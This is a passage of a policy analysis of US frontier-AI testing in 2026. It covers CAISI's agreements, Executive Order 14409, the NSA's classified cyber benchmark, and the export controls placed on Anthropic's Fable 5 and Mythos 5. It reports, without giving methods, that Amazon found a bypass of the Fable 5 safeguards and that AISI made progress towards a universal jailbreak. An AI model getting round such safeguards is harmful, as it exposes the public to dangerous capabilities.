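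As with AISI, however, access to models does not show how much the companies volunteered. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations combines tests from before and after release, and NIST did not break it down by year, so nobody can use it to compare developers' behaviour before and after November 2024.

The companies also had other reasons to sign. Google and Microsoft sell a lot of software to federal agencies, and refusing a request from the Commerce Department could have lost them goodwill. Meta's experience suggests how much pressure a reluctant company might face. On June 24, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was calling on Meta to submit its models as OpenAI and Google did. Meta may have delayed because it was uneasy about the NSA, or because its lawyers were slow. Either way, a signature that follows a public call from the White House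 is weaker evidence of trust than one a company offers freely.

### The dispute of May 2026

While CAISI was signing these agreements, officials were arguing over whether it should lead the work. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a centre for evaluating AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies. Commerce officials resisted. One person called the argument a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post report by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. A third group of aides opposed almost any regulation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

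The Commerce officials argued that testing run by intelligence agencies would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation, and that other countries would see safety tests as a weapon. This directly expresses the worry about candour, and it came from the department that dealt with developers every week. But these officials were also protecting their own department's role, and The Next Web names no company that had threatened to withdraw.

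There were also good arguments for giving the intelligence agencies a role. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the most capable hacking tools, though he also wanted a role for Commerce. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that the NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, also favoured involving the intelligence agencies for their knowledge of cybersecurity. He did not want them to control the process, because models also pose dangers outside the NSA's expertise, such as help with biological and chemical weapons.

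*White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a news report reposted on a blog, reports that an American official wanted intelligence agencies to be able to "study and exploit the tools" before Russia and China knew of them. The repost is a weak source, but if the account is right, some officials wanted early access for the NSA's own operations as well as for safety, which would have worried developers more.

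CAISI took down its announcement of the three new agreements on Friday, May 8, the same week it was published, because of what the Post called "sensitivity" at the White House, according to Uren. Its staff were told to remove the page but not why. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found only an error message at the page's address the following Monday, and later a redirect to CAISI's main site. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had presented the agreements as a sharp change from the administration's hands-off policy, which may be why the White House disliked the publicity.

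The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* noted that the deletion did not necessarily end the programme. None of the three companies commented publicly. Developers still had reason to worry that CAISI might be unable to keep a promise about their files, since it could not keep its own press release online against the wishes of the White House.

A draft executive order was ready by May 20, but Trump cancelled the signing the next day, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The investor David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, reportedly led the opposition to the draft. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that he welcomed the final version because cutting the review from 90 days to 30 let companies take part without delaying their releases. He did not ask for a smaller role for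 the NSA, which suggests that the industry's allies in government cared more about release dates than about which agency received the models, though Sacks was not speaking for the developers.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as printed in the Federal Register, requires the Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA, and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build the new process within 60 days. CISA is the civilian agency that helps defend federal networks. The three officials must consult several others, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

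The officials first develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Commerce, the department with the most experience of testing commercial models, helps to design the process but has no stated part in this main decision. Developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate".

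A developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. It would presumably have to describe the model or submit it for testing. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". This wording allows access to start more than 30 days before public release, although many summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release. A company that planned to give its model to banks and power companies on October 1, and to the public on November 1, could give the government access on September 1. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

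The order makes access to covered models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. "Use" matters most here because officials could, if they choose, limit the purposes for which test results are used, for example by barring anyone from using them to prepare an export order. The clause doesn't cover earlier discussions about whether a model qualifies as covered, which may already reveal a good deal.

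Two of the general provisions at the end of the order weaken the protection further. One preserves every power the law already gives a department, including Commerce's power over exports. The other provides that the order creates no right anyone can enforce against the United States in court. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law or a separate contract.

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, but this doesn't stop officials from acting under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that developers may in principle release a model over the government's objections, but know that they could face legal and financial retaliation. The order doesn't specify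 what happens if the two sides still disagree after 30 days.

A developer that stays out of the program can still be labeled, because the NSA can run its benchmark on a model once the public can use it. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, said, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Before a model's release, the NSA probably needs the developer's help to test it, so a company that fears the label can postpone it by sharing the model late.

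### What the lawyers told developers to weigh

Law firms wrote to their clients within weeks of the order. Ropes & Gray noted that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, would judge commercial models. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them, and they cannot comment on a draft as they could with an ordinary regulation. The firm said the 30-day window posed significant risks to developers' intellectual property and competitive position, and advised them to examine the terms closely before joining. It expected voluntary arrangements to become a standard that companies would find difficult to ignore.

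The same firm warned that submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency could cause developers outside the United States trouble with their own governments, which may regard the model as a national asset. The warning is about the NSA specifically, and the same review by a civilian institute would probably cause less trouble.

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gave more attention to the advantages. A company that takes part early may influence the choice of trusted partners and build credibility with national security agencies. The firm also told developers to check their contracts, since a promise to a customer or supplier might limit what they can show the government. From outside, withholding information for this reason would look the same as withholding it out of fear of the NSA.

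The Congressional Research Service expected participants to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attacks on it. AISI has received the least information on similar subjects. The Service also warned that federal systems holding so many sensitive details would attract hackers.

Neither firm advised its clients to stay out. Ropes & Gray noted that the details of the order's protections could still be negotiated, and Morrison Foerster suggested that developers evaluate whether to take part. The warnings deserve some skepticism, because law firms write such alerts partly to win business and so have an interest in finding risks that need a lawyer.

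### The order to stop publishing

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's article. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

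Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together. He also asked that CAISI be free to publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe models.

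Budd's examples were CAISI's September 2025 and May 2026 reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These reports revealed nothing that an American developer had told the government in confidence. A pause on reports about unreleased American models might have reassured their developers. Extending the pause to reports on DeepSeek did not make developers more candid, and it deprived the public of useful warnings.

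The pause also left developers unsure which office mattered and who would act on what they confided. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, and Cairncross were both holding technical meetings in Washington in mid-June, after the export-control order, while Cairncross was quarrelling with the Treasury secretary over the government's response to AI.

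### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On August 4, White House staff reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies present agreed to it. The White House announced no agreements (Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*), so the companies may have assented without signing anything.

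The White House did not publish the document. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still reported the document's main terms on the day of the meeting. It describes a covered model as one that is closed (its developer keeps the underlying files), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions, so developers have to judge for themselves whether they have anything to report. One participant later said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know such a model when they made one.

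Several terms are directly relevant to candour. Reviewers must keep submitted models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who opens them, which should reassure a developer worried about theft and would help investigators trace a leak. But officials from various agencies take part in the review, so more people see the model. Officials also encouraged companies to send versions as close to release as possible. This avoids testing a model that will soon change, but the government learns of any problem later than it could.

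Another reported term limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's staff might lose some or all use of it. If so, a company that took part could lose weeks of work with its best model, which would give it a strong reason, unrelated to the NSA, to submit late.

The companies had some influence on the text. They sent back objections to a draft, according to a second Axios article from September 9, also titled *Scoop* (2026). But at the August meeting, officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they have had to rely on memory. A company that suspected an official of breaking a confidentiality term would struggle to cite that term. The final version also had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that unreleased models cause. More than a month after the meeting, participants still did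 not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

A source told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which may explain why they would join on such terms. Developers had already been sharing models over the summer. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in advance. Both companies did so after the order had put the NSA in charge of the benchmark, so the agency's new role did not stop them. But developers were making these decisions under pressure, since the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 and Anthropic had just lost the use of two models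 abroad.

### The NSA's request for all models

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on August 27, "We want access to all the models." He reported many conversations with frontier developers but did not name them or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving one to test the security of classified systems. These arrangements would expose a developer to very different degrees. A company that provides the model through its own service keeps it on its own computers and can see how much the agency uses it, but it cannot observe a copy on a classified network.

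The NSA also wants models for its own work. A presidential directive issued three days after the order required defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and obtain the most advanced models without delay. The New York Times, as cited by Defense One, reported that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to assess how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

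So the agency that judges whether a model is dangerously good at hacking may also want it for that ability. A company that reports a striking new capability may gain a customer, and perhaps a protector when another department proposes restrictions. But the agency may be more interested in using a weakness the model has found than in helping to fix it. Kosiba's promise that people would check the agency's use of AI against surveillance law does little to address that risk, because the law he meant protects people under surveillance, not the companies that supply the tools.

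| | CAISI's agreements | Order 14409 and the August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A civilian institute | The NSA's director makes the determination; several offices review models |
| Main subject | National security risks, including biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber | Mostly hacking ability |
| Terms | Agreements between CAISI and each company | A document shown to companies without copies |
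| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Results | CAISI published some until officials ordered a pause in June 2026 | Classified; shared with developers "as appropriate" |

### Whom developers prefer to deal with

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes making CAISI the federal government's primary institution for frontier AI safety. Under the proposal, the most capable models would eventually have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a launch. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, told Politico the company would try to persuade Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI. He cited CAISI's sophisticated testing and its close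 relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also worried that developers would not know how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA, since nobody had told them where the threshold lay.

OpenAI's proposal would keep intelligence ties. National security agencies would lend CAISI people and data, and CAISI would get access to classified computers and could use assessments of developers to coordinate with those agencies and with foreign partners. OpenAI thus preferred the first design to the second, and accepted a good deal of onward sharing as part of it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the order "gets the balance right". But a company trying to change a president's mind has reason to praise him, so the proposal is probably a better guide to what OpenAI wanted.

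Anthropic's own proposal, eight days later, would give the government more power. It called for a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which officials could block or reverse a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The FAA is a civilian regulator, but using it as a model does not mean Anthropic wanted to exclude the NSA. Anthropic's conduct suggests it had no general objection to the NSA. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic fought the designation in court, yet by May the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was testing Mythos.

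OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's dealings with the NSA both suggest that developers care less about whether intelligence staff are present than about who is in charge, what the rules are and what the agency may do with the model. However, supplying a model to a customer is different from volunteering bad news about it.

### Two effects of secrecy

Classified review should make developers more willing to reveal a model's weaknesses, because rivals and customers do not read about failed tests and officials who leak the results risk prosecution. Classification is also justified because a published hacking benchmark would show attackers what to look for and let developers train their models to do well on it.

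Neither reason applies to the rules for handling what companies share. Publishing which offices may read a submission, how long they may keep it and what they may use it for would reveal nothing about the benchmark. While those rules stay private, Congress and the press cannot easily tell whether officials are following them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and apply it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, argued that it belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

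Semafor took the more forgiving view that the government was still inventing its process more than hiding it. The missing definitions support this. But a developer would find it just as hard to plan around unwritten rules as secret ones.

The invented figures used earlier show how the two effects can work against each other. In that example, a developer withheld a new hacking ability from an institute with an intelligence tie because the expected harm from disclosure, 14, exceeded the benefit, 12. Suppose classification cuts the chance of damage to the developer's reputation from 6 per cent to 1. The expected harm from that damage falls from 3 to 0.5 and the total falls to 11.5, so the developer now discloses. But suppose the secrecy also makes the developer suspicious, and it raises its estimate of the chance of export controls from 4 per cent to 5. The expected harm from export controls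 rises from 8 to 10 and the total rises to 13.5, so the developer withholds again. Export controls would hurt this developer four times as much as bad publicity, so a small increase in doubt about how officials will use a finding cancels most of the benefit of keeping the finding secret.

Officials could keep most of that benefit by classifying test results while publishing the rules on use. The administration instead kept the rules private and stopped CAISI's reports, which had been one of the few ways outsiders could learn which developers had supplied a model and when.

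## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use its two most advanced models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic had let the American and British governments test the models' safeguards before launch, and the NSA had reportedly been pressing for export controls. The case therefore comes closer than any other to confirming the fear that a developer's openness will lead to restrictions.

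### How export law can reach a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence and can refuse one. Exporters can usually check whether an item is on the bureau's public control list. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that the Biden administration planned to add model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to that list, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

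An is-informed letter lets the bureau bypass the list. It takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment, as Lawfare explains. Commerce has often sent such letters to American chip companies to control sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring a licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026).

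Under these rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The deemed-export rule extends the restriction to foreign persons inside the United States. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa asked Fable 5 a question from an office in San Francisco, Commerce would treat that as an export to Canada.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it send an "is-informed" letter when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

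It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user receives answers but never the weights or the source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power. Commerce could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

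A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Even if the legal basis is weak, that does little to reassure a developer deciding what to disclose, because the developer must obey the letter long before a court can rule on it.

### From the launch to the letter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and passed requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of vetted organisations that used it for defence.

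According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI and "the US government" had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic did not name the American body. It was probably CAISI, because CAISI had an agreement with Anthropic for such tests and Anthropic later said that CAISI had tested the original safeguards, though it did not say when. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test, but that no tester had completed one. A source close to the company told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and that the government had not objected.

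The report that led to the restriction came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, not from either institute. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. But a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Jassy's warning may not have been entirely his own idea (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

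At 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. The two sides disagree about what was said that day. David Sacks, who was advising the White House, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the specific national security concern.

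By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The letter took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. An internet address can suggest which country someone is in, but not their citizenship. Many businesses had built the models into their own software, where Anthropic could not see which employee was using them. Guessing would have been risky because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company would have had to keep away from models they might have helped build.

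### The repair and the end of the controls

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by June 14, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. Anthropic argued that weaker models already on the market could produce the results in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Officials maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous abilities. The restriction also disrupted American cyber agencies' access to the models, according to Defense One (2026).

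Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that this review took place before Commerce lifted the controls, so CAISI probably helped Anthropic get its models back. This is largely Anthropic's account, though, and officials had told CAISI that month to pause its public reports.

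Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26 that allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but it didn't mention Fable 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day.

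Sources disagree about whether Commerce withdrew the restriction completely. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the agency had "partially reversed" it. But according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic announced on June 30 that Commerce had notified it that the controls on both models were gone. Anthropic's account is better evidence because the company received the notice and would have faced penalties for misreading it.

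S&P Global may have been referring to the less formal limits that remained on Mythos 5. The legal restriction had ended completely, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government before giving the model to more partners in the United States and abroad. Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The word "approve" is striking because the government had ruled out mandatory licensing four weeks earlier.

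### What Kessler told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the bureau's budget before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), did not mention Anthropic or CAISI. He commented on both when answering questions, and S&P Global gives the fullest account of what he said.

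Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's reported warning. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation" of how risky it was to let the model spread. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessments were done elsewhere in the Commerce Department and cited CAISI.

Kessler was describing which office does the department's assessments. In the reported exchange, he did not say that CAISI had recommended the restriction or evaluated Fable 5 for this decision, or give the date or findings of any evaluation. "Our" evaluation could mean one by the bureau, the department or the whole government.

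In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), four House members, two from each party, had already asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the agencies and outside testers that had prepared them. They also asked whether any other developer had received a similar letter. Kessler's reported answers do not settle either point.

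He said that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments have a formal role in deciding ordinary licence applications. Without an interagency review, there may be no formal record of what the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, advised.

Later Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they don't follow the process in the June executive order. A developer could reasonably hear this as a threat, but Kessler was talking about future companies and did not say that Anthropic had failed to follow the process.

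Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Such standards would make the next decision easier to predict, but this description does not identify the standard Anthropic failed to meet.

### Whether CAISI informed the decision

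Kessler's testimony is the main evidence that CAISI played a part. It is plausible because CAISI had a testing agreement with Anthropic and belongs to the same department as the bureau. Officials also had only about a day between Jassy's warning and their ultimatum to evaluate Amazon's report. If Kessler's evaluation was more substantial than a day allows, it probably drew on earlier work, which could have included CAISI's tests.

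CAISI's involvement is possible but unproven, and there is also evidence against it. An administration official told Axios on the day of the letter that Commerce had acted because another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. CAISI also later praised the original safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with advising an emergency ban, although its researchers could have thought the safeguards strong and still considered the underlying model too dangerous to export.

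If CAISI informed the decision, its test results reached export officials without needing an intelligence agency to pass them on. Developers would then have reason to worry about any institute that shares a department with a regulator. A purpose limitation would address that worry more directly than cutting the institute's links with the NSA.

### Whether officials used Anthropic's own information against it

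Further evidence for this claim concerns a list of customers rather than a safety test. Several weeks before the launch, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations that it planned to admit to Mythos Preview, and the officials approved the list. Anthropic later told them that about 50 more had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, but the episode damaged its relationship with national security officials. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise.

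This sequence resembles the path to export controls that developers fear, and the letter's stated reason also fits. The letter cited the risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That is closer to a worry about who had access to Mythos than about a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. But Commerce may have chosen the provision on military intelligence users simply because it was the quickest available.

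The case is weaker as evidence that the government punished candour. Anthropic reported the additional organisations after it had admitted them, so officials may have been angry about the access itself. The 111 names it submitted in advance brought no known penalty. There is no evidence that the list reached the NSA through CAISI. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* adds another reason for caution: Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose account makes Amazon's warning look less decisive.

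The NSA may also have formed its view by using Mythos. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours, according to Defense One. No report links this to the push for export controls. If there was a link, the NSA's use of Anthropic's model gave it a reason to restrict the company.

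Anthropic had also warned that Mythos was dangerous. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company invited scrutiny by loudly drawing attention to the model's hacking abilities. But these warnings were public, and they also advertised how capable the model was. If the warnings contributed to the restriction, a developer might respond by saying less in public while telling the institutes just as much.

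### What the restriction punished

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned within two days of the letter that it could discourage AI companies from being transparent with the government. Anthropic had told officials about its launch, let them test the safeguards and published an unflattering result from AISI, yet it was the company that lost its product. A less open rival might have attracted less attention.

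Officials suggested the opposite lesson, that companies get into trouble when they avoid the government's process. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the new executive order. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration so that the government could secure its own systems first. On this view, developers should share more with the government and do so earlier.

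But Anthropic had hardly any process to avoid, because it launched its models seven days into the 60 that the executive order gave officials to design one. The company had also been working closely with several departments and national security agencies on the approach behind the order. Officials apparently did not ask for a longer pre-launch review when Anthropic told them the date.

The events of June 12 suggest a simpler explanation, that Lutnick sent the letter because officials wanted the models taken down and Anthropic left them running while it argued. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have restricted the models if Anthropic had moved to fix the weakness or pause access. Anthropic disputes that it refused a fix, but both sides agree that officials asked it to withdraw the models and that they were still available when the letter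 arrived.

If that is right, Commerce punished Anthropic more for resisting a demand than for being candid or staying outside a process. Developers could still become more guarded, because each finding they report gives officials another occasion to make a demand. Anthropic's experience suggests that developers may have less than two hours to comply.

### The supply-chain designation and GPT-5.6

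Some observers suspected that the real reason for the order was Anthropic's earlier refusal to lift limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which had never happened to an American business before. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) dates the designation to early March, while Just Security dates it to February.

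Hostile officials could have treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have treated a rival. Sacks had called it "woke", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had also attacked it publicly. The 90-minute deadline fits this suspicion, as does Anthropic's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other unrestricted models could do what Amazon's report described. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was meant to punish Anthropic or reflected "extreme national-security hawkery".

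Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. His denial is weak evidence on its own, given his history with the company. The better evidence against a link is that the NSA had been using Mythos despite the designation, and that the White House soon asked Anthropic's main rival to hold back a model too.

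That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose broad release the White House asked the company to delay, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. OpenAI showed the model to the government and released it in stages. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names the government had received. The public release followed on July 9.

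| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government intervened | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Form | Binding letter after a 90-minute ultimatum | Request |
| Company's response | Disputed the danger, then complied with the letter | Agreed to a staged release |
| Effect on the public | No access from June 12 to July 1 | Wider release 13 days after the first stage |

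The government also restrained OpenAI, with which it had much better relations, so it is less likely to have acted only out of hostility to Anthropic. Hostility may still have been a reason it treated Anthropic more harshly. But OpenAI had not yet released its model, so the government could ask for a delay instead of a recall, and OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic argued. Is-informed letters are private, so other developers may also have received them.

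### Whether developers became less open

Developers' later public actions do not bear out Murphy's warning. On June 30 Anthropic promised to give the government more access to important new models and their safeguards before release, and to have its own engineers work alongside the testers. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat intelligence before publishing it, and supply computing power for government research. OpenAI and Google gave the government early access to models that summer. There is no public case of a developer telling CAISI or the NSA less because of the June letter.

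Not all of this was truly voluntary. Anthropic made its promises on the day it regained the right to sell its best model abroad. Bove notes that the company was also preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. "Companies will not screw with the White House", one person told Axios. Fear of the government can lead a company to make many formal disclosures but also make it reluctant to mention findings that nobody has asked about.

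The earlier inequality helps explain how both could happen. It counts only how much telling the institute *adds* to the chance of export controls, and after June a developer that stayed silent also risked controls, because another company might report the problem first. The figures below are again invented, in millions of dollars. As in the earlier example with an intelligence tie, disclosure brings a benefit of 12, export controls would cost 200, and the expected harms to trade secrets and reputation are 3 each.

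| Finding | Chance of export controls if disclosed | Chance if withheld | Added expected harm from controls | Total expected harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness that customers could discover | 4% | 6% | 200 × −2% = −4 | 3 − 4 + 3 = 2 | Disclose |
| Strange episode in training that only staff know about | 4% | 0.5% | 200 × 3.5% = 7 | 3 + 7 + 3 = 13 | Withhold |

The developer reports the weakness because a rival or customer may otherwise do so, which could bring a harsher response. It does not report the training episode because silence is still fairly safe. Anthropic's promises fit this pattern. They cover models, safeguards, jailbreaks and misuse, much of which outsiders could discover, but do not mention unexpected findings from training. They also leave Anthropic to judge which jailbreaks are "significant", although it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others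 on a common scale of severity.

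## Encryption weaknesses reported to the NSA

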